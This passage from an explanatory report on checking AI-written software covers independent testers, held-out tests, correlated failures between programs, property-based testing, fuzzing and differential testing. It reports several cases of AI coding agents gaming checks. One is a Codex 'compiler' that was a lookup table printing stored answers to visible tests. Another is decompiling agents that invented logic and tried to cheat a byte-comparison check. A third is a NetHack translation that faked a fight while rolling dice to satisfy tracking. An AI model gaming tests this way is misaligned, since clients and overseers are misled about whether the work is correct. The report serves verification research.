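Having a model read the transcripts is cheaper than having people read them, but it introduces new errors. To shorten the sessions, Tang and colleagues cut the middle out of long agent turns, leaving as little as 500 characters per turn in the longest sessions, so a failed test could easily be in the missing part. Their model first reported 29,896 problems, and a second check rejected nearly half. Sometimes the model had attributed a failure to the agent even though the log lacked the files or tool outputs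 needed to judge it.

In the cases that Yang and colleagues followed, dealing with a false claim after it was found took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than half an hour.

Yang and colleagues recommend focusing on the claims that determine whether someone accepts or deploys the work. For the invoicing service, the client could search the transcripts for the last change to the payment code and check whether the tests ran after it and what they printed. The client could also look for tests that the builder edited after they failed. The faults that the builder found and fixed are also worth collecting, because a verifier can turn each one into a test and many may be missing from the commit messages, as they were in Monperrus's operating system.

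A client who is mainly worried about double charges should search for a test that interrupts a payment and retries it. If the search finds one, the client can compare the test's expected result with the specification. Otherwise, the client can interrupt and retry a payment on a test account, which would probably take less time than reading one long session.

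## What does independent testing add, and how independent must the tester be?

A client who interrupts and retries a payment on a test account is acting as a verifier. The client hasn't seen the builder's code, doesn't share a language model's tendencies, and could lose money if the test wrongly passes. A developer who asks a second model to test the service gets only some of these advantages, so it matters which ones improve the evidence.

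### Tests the builder never saw

Programs that pass nearly all their visible tests can do far worse on held-out ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agents received a specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combined features.

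For the invoicing service, visible tests might check late fees, part payments and foreign currencies separately. A held-out test might combine all three by issuing an invoice in dollars, recording a part payment and then letting the invoice become overdue. The specification covers that case, so a correct program would pass both kinds of test.

Zhao and colleagues compared the shares of visible and held-out tests that each program passed. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but Claude Code's programs scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out ones. The gap tended to grow with the size of the task. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap (the one only a tenth of runs exceeded) grew by about 27 points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length explained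 only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor of the gap for any single project.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database | 100% | 35% | Each kind of query worked alone, but the parts couldn't share information. |
| A C compiler by Codex | 97% | 0% | It recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers. |
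| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | It accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. |

Codex's compiler was a 2,900-line lookup table. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed together. An agent that tried honestly to combine them and failed would have the same gap as one that cheated. Showing agents some tests of combined features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. Some combinations are probably just hard to program. Whatever the cause, the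 client gets a program that is worse than the visible tests suggest. ImpossibleBench, which Sion and April describe, isolates shortcuts by setting tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so a program that follows the specification can't pass.

The third program in the table shows that tests written by outsiders can also miss errors. It is a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passes all of the more than 900 programs in a well-known test suite for the GCC compiler, but it also accepts some invalid code, such as a program that declares the same variable twice. The suite doesn't test for such errors because all its programs are valid C. People with no connection to Claude wrote the suite, though the builder could see their tests.

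### Would the project's maintainers accept the work?

A maintainer can reject a change for a reason that no test covers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests that models had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. METR, which evaluates AI models, did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each one.

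METR estimates that the maintainers would reject about half of the pull requests that passed the benchmark's tests. This estimate accounts for the maintainers' own inconsistency. When they reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the model's score on the tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

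Some rejections were about style or the project's coding standards, so we can't count half of the programs as faulty. In other cases, the change broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models would probably do better.

The experiment also shows that human reviewers judge changes inconsistently. These maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. By contrast, when they looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

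### Independent in what respect?

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Sion and April adapt them to coding agents:

- **Technical independence** concerns what the verifier knows and how it works. It does not share the builder's conversation, explanations or tests, and it may be a different model.
- **Managerial independence** concerns who controls the verifier. The builder's own process must not start it, configure it or stop it.
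- **Financial independence** concerns who controls the budget. A model has no budget of its own, so Sion and April replace this with independence of incentives: the verifier must not gain from the builder's success.

A developer can separate the tester from the builder to different degrees.

| Tester | What the tester no longer shares with the builder | What they may still share |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh context | The conversation and the builder's explanations | The model's habits and blind spots |
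| A different model | The same training | The specification, overlapping training text, and a developer who wants to release |
| A different person in the same team | A model's way of reading the specification | The specification, the deadline and the manager |
| A different organisation with its own budget | The developer's deadline and control | The specification and common human mistakes |

Managerial independence matters even if the verifier is excellent. If the verifier has a 15% chance of missing a certain fault each time it writes a test suite, five independent runs give a 56% chance that at least one suite misses it. As with transcripts, the developer could then publish only a suite that the software passed. The developer may do this in good faith, believing that the other suites were wrong. The client can avoid the problem by commissioning the tests and receiving every result.

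### A fresh context against a second provider

Sion and April tested two forms of technical independence. They used three small web services, each with a specification of ten requirements. They wrote one themselves, which stores documents and takes payments much like the invoicing service. Two models that took no other part in the comparison, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, wrote the other two, for booking rooms and lending equipment. The researchers ran the following procedure five times for each service:

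1. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the builder, received the specification and some visible tests. It wrote the program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to fix problems.
2. In a fresh conversation, Sonnet 5.5 acted as the verifier. It first wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code. It then read the program and added more tests, some of them aimed at small deliberate changes that its first tests had missed.
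3. GPT-5.5, from another provider, did the same job as a second verifier.
4. The researchers ran all the test suites on 46 faulty versions of the services. Each version contained one seeded fault that the visible tests didn't catch.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments (14 faults) | Room booking (17) | Equipment loans (15) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
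| The same model in a fresh context | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Another provider's model | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The fresh-context verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, and one fault less often. The two detected the other 34 equally often. Such a lopsided result would be unlikely if the two were equally good (p = 0.006, after a correction for testing two hypotheses).

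One of the faults concerned idempotency keys, which a program sends with a payment so that the service can recognise a retry and avoid charging twice. Under the specification, the key belongs to the user, but the faulty version tied it to the login session, so a user who logged in again before retrying could pay twice. The builder had handled this correctly in its own program but never tested it. Its tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten chances, while the fresh-context verifier caught them in six of the ten.

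If a correct program always passes, these averages give a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 (1 ÷ 0.149) for a pass on the builder's tests and about 22 (1 ÷ 0.046) for a pass on the fresh-context verifier's tests. A client who started at even odds that the program was correct would become 87% confident after the first kind of pass, or 96% after the second. Both figures are probably too optimistic for real faults. Every program the builder wrote in this experiment was correct, so all the faults were artificial and none came from misreading the specification. The experiment therefore can't show how well a verifier catches a builder's own mistakes. Konstantinou and colleagues used faulty programs that models had written, and their test writers caught far fewer faults.

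The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fresh context either. The verifier's only job was testing, and it got extra rounds to strengthen its tests. Sion and April did not have the builder do the same extra work in its original conversation, so that work may explain some of the improvement.

A verifier from a different provider may still be useful. The study compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may simply be worse at this task than Sonnet 5.5. It also used fewer tokens, about 70,000 per run against 126,000 for the fresh-context Sonnet. But GPT-5.5 didn't detect any fault more often than Sonnet did, so there's no sign here that it was good at finding what Sonnet missed.

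### When correct programs fail the verifier's tests

Sion and April also tried using the tests as a release gate, which blocks a program if any test fails. With the fresh-context verifier's tests, the gate blocked the program in 14 of 15 runs, although every program was correct.

Most of the blocks came from a defect in the researchers' software for running the tests. Programmers often write one test and supply a list of inputs for it, but the software ran these tests without any inputs, so they crashed on every program, including the reference versions. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests the researchers had counted as invalid. When they ran those tests properly, the gate still blocked 8 of the 15 programs. After they also removed the tests that failed on the reference version, it blocked 2.

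If a gate blocks 14 of 15 correct programs, a block is almost no evidence that a program is faulty. Even if the gate also blocked every faulty program, a client who gave a program a 50% chance of being correct would lower that only to 48% after a block. If the gate blocked 8 of 15 correct programs, the chance would fall to 35%, and if it blocked 2 of 15, to 12%. The client therefore needs to see why each test failed.

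The builder helped catch bad tests. The verifier sent it a description of each failure but not the test itself, and the builder could object. In one run, it pointed out that the verifier's tests were being called without their inputs, and left its program unchanged. No program became incorrect because of a bad test. A builder's objection doesn't prove that a test is wrong, but the client can use it to decide which tests to compare with the specification first.

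### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

Two people working separately can misunderstand the same sentence. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) measured how often this happens in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. Supporters of the method assumed that the versions would fail independently, so that two would rarely be wrong together. Whether errors are independent matters for testing too, because a verifier who works out an expected value is repeating part of the builder's job.

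Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million more. Six never failed, and the others each passed more than 99% of the tests.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

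Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, and another failed 37 times, always on tests that the first also failed. The shared faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so attending different ones did not keep the students from making the same mistakes.

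Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They don't blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Another possible explanation is that ordinary testing removes individual slips but leaves shared misconceptions. This would also apply to a coding agent, which usually fixes whatever its tests catch before anyone else sees the program.

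Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one problem, and the programs were short and written mostly by inexperienced programmers. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. A second version can still be useful. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that using different versions can improve reliability, but no agreement on how much.

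### The arithmetic of two testers

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why choosing people independently doesn't make their failures independent. Their model concerns programmers whose programs fail on some inputs, but the same algebra applies to testers who miss faults.

Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen tester misses a particular fault. This is the fault's difficulty. Two testers, chosen separately, both miss that fault with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all the faults gives

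Pr(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The second step follows from the definition of variance. If every fault is equally difficult, the variance is zero and the testers' misses are independent. Otherwise, the testers miss more faults together than they would if their misses were independent.

For example, suppose testers miss half of the faults 2% of the time and the other half 28% of the time. On average, a tester misses 15%. If all faults were equally difficult, two testers would both miss 0.15² = 2.25%. With the two levels of difficulty, the answer is

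(0.02² + 0.28²) ÷ 2 = 3.94%

The second tester is still very useful, reducing the share of missed faults from 15% to about 4%. But a client who assumed the two testers miss faults independently would underestimate the remaining risk by more than 40%.

Assuming that test suites miss faults independently causes a larger error when some faults are nearly impossible for a tester to find. Sonnet 5.5 wrote 20 test suites for Sion and April's equipment service, as builder or as verifier, under four conditions. All 20 caught the same 14 of the 15 faults and missed the other one, a miss rate of 6.7%. If the misses were independent, two suites would both miss only 0.44% of the faults. But every pair missed the same 6.7%, so the second suite caught nothing new. GPT-5.5 also missed the same fault every time.

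This formula assumes that both testers come from the same population. If they come from different populations, each fault has two difficulties, and the covariance between them replaces the variance:

Pr(both miss) = (mean of θ₁ × mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

A negative covariance means one tester tends to be good at finding the faults the other misses. Suppose the second tester misses 28% of the faults that are easy for the first and only 2% of the hard ones. Each still misses 15% overall, but together they miss 0.02 × 0.28 = 0.56%, compared with 2.25% if they missed faults independently.

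A client should choose a second tester whose weaknesses differ from the first tester's. A different name or employer helps only if it brings that difference. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) found in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the value of combining techniques depends on both how effective each one is and how they depend on each other.

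### Do different language models fail differently?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with models instead of students. It used the same specification with 23 models, five agent tools (such as Claude Code and Codex) and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests.

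In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The programs that failed at least once formed 158 pairs in which the two programs came from different agent tools. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but sometimes a smaller circle contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6. A verifier that worked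 out the expected answer in the same way would miss the mistake.

Combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, including those of the worst program, which failed more than 10,000 times. It couldn't remove the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it, so the worst groups still failed 419 times. None of the Codex programs that passed the first 200 tests failed at all, so choosing the best builder would have worked better here than voting.

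Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied a wider range of problems. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. For each pair of programs that passed some basic tests, the researchers counted how many of the remaining tests both failed, and compared this with

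expected shared failures = (failures of the first × failures of the second) ÷ number of tests

For example, if two programs each fail six of 30 tests, they would share an average of 1.2 failures by chance. On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the figure was 71.8%.

Programs from different models had less similar failures than programs from the same model, which made voting more effective. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model.

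Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Telling the builder's model to "think like a sceptical tester" may therefore do little to change its blind spots, although Nogueira and colleagues tested this on programs, not test suites.

These measurements can't separate the effect of shared training from that of test difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that even models with nothing in common would fail together more often than chance predicts if some tests were harder than others. Most of the models in the study are also much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

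It isn't clear whether better models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, mainly on multiple-choice questions. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, as did models from the same developer. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both results could be right.

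For the invoicing service, a second model is less likely than the builder's model to repeat the misreading of "more than 30 days", but more likely than an independent tester. A client choosing between models should put ability first, because a weak tester still misses a lot even if its mistakes differ from the builder's.

A client can compare testers directly by seeding the software with known faults. Suppose the first tester catches 85 out of 100. A second tester who catches only 70 is valuable if those include 10 of the 15 that the first one missed, but finds nothing new if they include none. The client should ask which faults each tester caught, as well as how many.

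### The price of an outside tester

The extra tokens are probably the smallest drawback of independent testing. In Sion and April's experiment, independent verification used between 67,000 and 126,000 tokens per run, beyond what the builder used. That is modest for software that takes card payments, although a service with more than ten requirements would need more.

Sorting out false oracles takes more human effort. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests in that experiment were wrong, but a release gate requires every test to pass. A suite of 100 tests, each with an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, has about a 50% chance of containing at least one false oracle.

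Models make more of these errors when a task has many valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write programs that judge other agents' work on 222 tasks, such as carrying out a bank customer's request or repairing code. Depending on which model wrote them, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

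In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker whose list of permitted operations omitted a harmless query that the task allowed. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions that Yin and colleagues tried. Astra's own trial solution didn't include the query either, and Astra submitted the checker without confirming that a complete valid solution would pass. The verifier made the mistake here, but a builder's code and tests can share a mistake in the same way.

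GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score in the main comparison. Its checkers accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. At those rates, a client who initially thought the software had a 50% chance of being correct should raise that to about 93% after a pass, but lower it only to about 26% after a rejection. A failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass, but here it is weaker because the checkers reject so many valid solutions.

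Yin and colleagues recommend checking that a verifier accepts a correct solution and other solutions the task permits. This is difficult for a new service, because nobody has a version they know is correct. The client can instead ask which sentence of the specification each failed test relies on. If no sentence supports the test, the tester may have invented a requirement, or the specification may have left out something it should have settled.

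An outside tester's questions about the specification can be its most useful output. In Sion and April's experiment, verifiers that wrote tests before seeing the code raised at least one such question in 91% of runs. One asked whether an empty idempotency key was valid, a point the researchers had deliberately left open and the builder never raised.

An outside tester can also fail to ask an important question because it doesn't know what the software is for. The specification for the documents service didn't say whether an administrator could read everyone's documents, and no model in the experiment asked. The developer of the invoicing service may know about needs that the specification leaves out, such as the accountant's, but a tester with only the specification won't.

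The developer should therefore tell the tester who uses the service and what they need, but leave out the builder's explanations of how the code works. The tester will inherit any mistake in the developer's understanding, but the client can reduce that risk by adding test cases from their own business, such as an invoice that two people need to approve.

Models have made organisational independence much cheaper. A client who once had to hire a testing firm can now give the specification to a capable model in a fresh session, pay for the tokens and keep every result. The developer then doesn't control which tests run or which failures the client sees, even if the client uses the same model that built the service.

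## Which testing methods find what example tests miss?

Even an independent tester who writes examples one at a time checks only the cases they think of. Several testing methods instead generate the cases or get the expected answers from a source other than the tester.

Consider the rule that the invoicing service must never charge a client twice for one payment. The builder might implement it with an idempotency key, which stays the same when the client's program retries a payment:

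```python
def pay(user, key, amount):
    earlier = find_receipts(user, key)
    if len(earlier) > 0:
        return earlier[0]
    receipt = bank.charge(user, amount)
    save_receipt(user, key, receipt)
    return receipt
```

The obvious test pays twice with the same key and checks that the bank recorded one charge, and it passes. But suppose the bank takes the money and its reply gets lost. `bank.charge` stops with a timeout error, so the function never reaches `save_receipt`. The retry finds no earlier receipt and charges the client again. The same can happen if two copies of a request arrive almost together, because both may look for a receipt before either has saved one.

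| Method | What the tester does | What decides whether the result is right |
|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | States a rule and generates many cases | The rule |
| Metamorphic testing | Runs related cases and compares them | A relation that must hold between the results |
| Fuzzing | Sends huge numbers of strange inputs | Usually whether the program crashes, hangs or misuses memory |
| Differential testing | Runs two programs on the same inputs | The other program |
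| Conformance testing | Runs the tests published for a standard or a similar product | The people who wrote those tests |
| Mutation analysis | Makes small changes to the program and reruns its tests | The current program, which serves as the baseline |
| Static analysis | Examines the code without running it | General rules about code |

### State a rule and generate the cases

A property is a rule that must hold for every valid input. Property-based testing checks the following statement on a sample of inputs:

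for every x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here x is an input, f(x) is the program's output, pre(x) means that x is valid, and P is the rule. For the payment code, x is a whole sequence of events, and the rule is that the bank records at most one charge for each combination of user and key.

The tester writes a generator, which builds random inputs, and an oracle, which checks the rule. A library such as QuickCheck for Haskell or Hypothesis for Python does the rest. A generator for the payment service could string together steps like these in any order:

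- pay with a new key
- pay again with an earlier key
- lose the bank's next reply
- log out and back in

If a sequence of 14 steps leads to a double charge, the library shrinks it. It removes steps and reduces amounts for as long as the test still fails, and might end with this:

1. Lose the bank's next reply.
2. Pay 1 with key A.
3. Pay 1 with key A again.

A developer can usually work out the cause from three steps, which is much harder with 14.

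Which faults a property-based test finds depends largely on its generator, the code that produces the test's inputs. If the generator creates a new random key for every payment, no key will repeat, and the test will never try a retry. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, call a condition that ties one input to another a relational constraint, and note that it usually requires a custom generator. To find the fault with simultaneous requests, the generator would also have to send requests in parallel.

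Luck matters too. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If one sequence in 100 contains a lost reply followed by a retry with the same key, the chance of finding the fault is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 1,000 sequences, it is above 99.99%.

The rule can also be too weak. A service that never charges anyone satisfies "at most one charge". Naziri and colleagues give a similar example, in which a test checks only that a sorting function returns its output in order, so a function that loses some of the numbers would still pass. The payment test therefore also needs a rule that whenever the service reports a successful payment, the bank must have exactly one charge for that amount.

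Naziri and colleagues studied whether models can write property-based tests for large programs. They applied Agentic-PBT to ten widely used programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. Agentic-PBT is a set of instructions for a coding agent to read a program, propose properties, write and run the tests, and report the failures it classifies as real bugs.

They filed 180 bug reports. In 44 cases, someone else had independently reported the same bug after the model's training cutoff. Of the other 136, the programs' maintainers had confirmed 65, rejected 3 and not yet answered the rest. The confirmed bugs came from all ten programs. Most of these programs have had years of testing, so the properties found faults that many example tests had missed. But the programs are established products rather than ones a model wrote from scratch, so the results don't show how many faults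 the method would find in the invoicing service.

Some properties were hard to check because the program didn't expose the relevant behaviour. For example, cronie runs jobs on a schedule that the user writes in a text file, and one test had to exceed one of cronie's limits just to reveal how cronie had read a line of that file. The payment test has the same problem if it checks only the service's replies, because the service replies "Paid" whether it made one charge or two. The tester needs access to the bank's list of charges, or a simulated bank that keeps one.

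### Compare related runs when nobody knows the answer

Suppose the client wants to check the total the service reports after a year of part payments, refunds and currency conversions. Working out the right total by hand could take days. Metamorphic testing avoids this by running the program twice, on inputs that differ in a known way, and checking whether the outputs relate as they should.

To test retries, the client could simulate a year of payments, then simulate it again with every tenth payment sent twice under the same key. The two totals should match. If the second is higher, the service has charged somebody twice, and the client can tell this without knowing the correct total. Similarly, swapping the order of payments by two unrelated customers should not change their final balances.

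A metamorphic test can't detect an error that affects both runs equally. If the service wrongly adds a late fee on day 30, it does so with or without the retries, and the totals still match. The relation can also be wrong. Paying an invoice in two halves should leave the same balance as paying it at once, unless the service charges a fixed fee per payment.

Models already write many tests that compare the output with that of another run or another implementation instead of checking it against a stated condition. Such comparisons made up 41% of the oracles in Naziri and colleagues' study.

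### Fuzzing finds crashes, but not double charges

A fuzzer sends a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Choosing them completely at random wastes most of the effort, because the program rejects nearly all of them straight away. A coverage-guided fuzzer learns from what each input reaches:

1. It starts with a few valid inputs.
2. It picks one and changes part of it.
3. It runs the program and records which parts of the code the input reached.
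4. If the input reached new code, the fuzzer keeps it for further changes.
5. It goes back to step 2, often millions of times.

The fuzzer has no correct output to compare against, so it looks for failures that would be wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. Testers often add sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. Without a sanitizer, a program may read memory it has already released and keep running with no visible error.

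Fuzzing the payment service might turn up a malformed amount that crashes it. The fuzzer might also trigger a double charge, but it wouldn't report it, because the service didn't crash. The tester can add a check that crashes the service when the bank records a second charge for the same key, so that the fuzzer reports the double charge like any other crash. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* similarly describes using a fuzzer to break assumptions about a program.

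Fuzzing led to fixes in Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, after its AI-written code had passed its tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The new version passed all the existing tests before it went into the main code. Sumner's team later set up continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, which read JavaScript, style sheets and other formats. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to around 15 pull requests with fixes.

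The client shouldn't divide 3 by 100 billion to get a failure rate, because fuzzed inputs are strange on purpose and a parser can return the wrong result without crashing.

Fuzzers and property-based tests seem to find different faults. Naziri and colleagues compared Agentic-PBT with two fuzzers, MetaMut and GrayC, on the compilers GCC and Clang. MetaMut found 23 crashes, GrayC found 4 and Agentic-PBT found 4, with no crash in common. In the compilers and PostgreSQL, Agentic-PBT covered 73% to 85% as much code as the best specialised tool. But most of the bugs Agentic-PBT found were wrong results, which a fuzzer would have missed without a rule to check them against. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that a fuzzer supplies the inputs and a model takes the rules from the documentation.

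### Run a trusted program alongside the new one

If an older program already does the job, it can serve as the oracle. Differential testing gives both programs the same inputs and looks for differences in their outputs.

Suppose the client is replacing a system they trust with the invoicing service. They could replay last year's requests on both, with each connected to its own simulated bank, and include some lost replies. They have to compare side effects as well as replies, such as the charges at the bank, the stored receipts and the emails sent, because both systems might answer "Paid" to a retry when only one of them has charged twice.

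The method works especially well for translating a program into another language, because the old version defines what the new one should do. For example, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how the Ladybird web browser's founder used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust. The work took two weeks and hundreds of small prompts. Kling decided what to translate, in what order and roughly how the result should look.

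This part of the engine reads JavaScript and turns it into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine runs. Kling required the output of the Rust version to match the C++ version byte for byte. He checked this in three ways:

- Test262, the public test suite for the JavaScript language, contains 52,898 tests. None of them got worse.
- Ladybird's own 12,461 regression tests didn't get worse either.
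- Kling browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep, and compared their output for every piece of JavaScript they received.

In its February update, Ladybird (2026) reported that the Rust version was on by default on every platform.

This is stronger evidence than a model's own tests, even though Kling was the developer and not an outside verifier. The C++ program supplied the expected output, so the models couldn't influence what counted as right. The websites supplied inputs that neither Kling nor the models had chosen. But the comparison can't reveal faults already in the C++ version, because a faithful translation copies them. "No regressions" means only that the new version does no worse than the old one.

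Maurice Heumann's team had no such check when it used agents to decompile a first-person shooter, which means reconstructing readable source code from the finished game (*500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann, 2026). Three agents did the work and a fourth reviewed it. After a month, they had covered about 80% of the game, and it could start, show its menu and load maps.

The code was easy to read, but it was wrong in many places. The agents had invented some logic and removed other logic as unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory reads with lookups that were orders of magnitude slower. The reviewer let much of this through because it accepted the worker agents' comments justifying their changes instead of checking the original game. Heumann concluded that the team had never properly defined "correctness", and that the agents needed an automatic pass-or-fail check.

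The team then added a check that compares the reconstructed functions with the original game byte for byte. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the agents at first tried to cheat it. By October 2026, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched exactly. The 16% that were present but didn't match aren't necessarily wrong, since two functions can compile to different bytes and still do the same thing. A check this strict gives some false alarms, but it doesn't rely on anyone's judgment. It also has to run somewhere the builder can't change it.

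#### Two programs with the same screen

A comparison can detect only differences in what it records. *Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) examines a contest in which coding agents translate NetHack, an old text-based dungeon game, from C into JavaScript. The organisers test each translation on 88 recorded games and compare its screen with the original's after every key press. The contestants can see half of the recordings.

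In one visible recording, a pony bites a zombie and destroys it. Two contestants, Xeophon and lockwo, both produced the right screens. The fight looked quite different underneath:

| After the bite | Original game | lockwo | Xeophon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The zombie's hit points | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2, but the zombie is gone |
| The pony's hit points | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 7 |

Xeophon's code had a special case for a saddled pony, in which the code rolled the dice, ignored the results and deleted the zombie. Rolling the dice probably helped because the contest also tracks how often a program calls the random number generator.

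Lockwo's code calculated the damage correctly. Its developer, Owen Lockwood, had changed both the original game and the translation to record the same hidden facts after each key press, such as every monster's position and health. A comparison tool then reported the first difference and the part of the C code it came from, so the agent had a reason to fix the cause of a problem instead of its symptoms.

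Xeophon still led the agents' leaderboard in July 2026 with a nearly perfect score on the visible games, but its score fell much further than lockwo's on the secret games. In one secret game, Xeophon put a monster three squares from its proper place. The screens still matched for sixty key presses because the monster was in the dark. Comparing two contestants can't establish how much the hidden comparison helped, because they also differed in other ways, but the pony's code clearly had a fault that the visible output couldn't reveal.

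The stored receipt would be the invoicing service's equivalent of the hidden hit points. Two systems may show the client the same error message after a payment times out, but only the one that recorded the attempt can handle the retry safely.

Differential testing is harder for a new program, because no trusted version exists. The client could have another model write a second version and compare their outputs. Any difference would mean at least one is wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since models often make the same mistakes.

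### Borrow the tests that others have published

A conformance suite is a set of tests that anyone can run to see whether a program follows a standard or behaves like an established product. Test262 is one for JavaScript. The people who wrote it didn't write the program under test, and they worked from the standard rather than the program's code.

Bun aims to replace Node.js, another program for running JavaScript, so its team runs many of Node's own tests. Jarred Sumner, Ciro and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, the announcement of the first full release in Rust, give the results for each module. A client who read only the best ones would get the wrong impression of the whole:

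| Module | What it does | Node's tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| `sqlite` | Works with a small database | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| `http` | Handles web requests | 403 of 415 (97%) |
| `crypto` | Encrypts and signs data | 123 of 135 (91%) |
| `test_runner` | Runs tests | 28 of 81 (35%) |
| `inspector` | Helps with debugging | 22 of 110 (20%) |

Publishing these figures lets developers look up the modules they depend on. A test suite can miss faults even when every test passes. Before Bun's team merged the translation, Bun's own tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks on one Linux system, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were running. Yet a Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), lists 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before the translation and then broke. The developers say they have fixed them. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes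 the model that did the translation, so the company has an interest in how the project looks.

Nobody has published a conformance suite for this invoicing service, but public suites may exist for parts of it that follow a standard, such as the way it gives an accounting app access to invoices. The builder can usually see a public suite, though, and may write code that satisfies the tests without following the rest of the standard. The C compiler that passed the GCC tests but accepted invalid programs had this weakness.

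### Mutation analysis tests the tests

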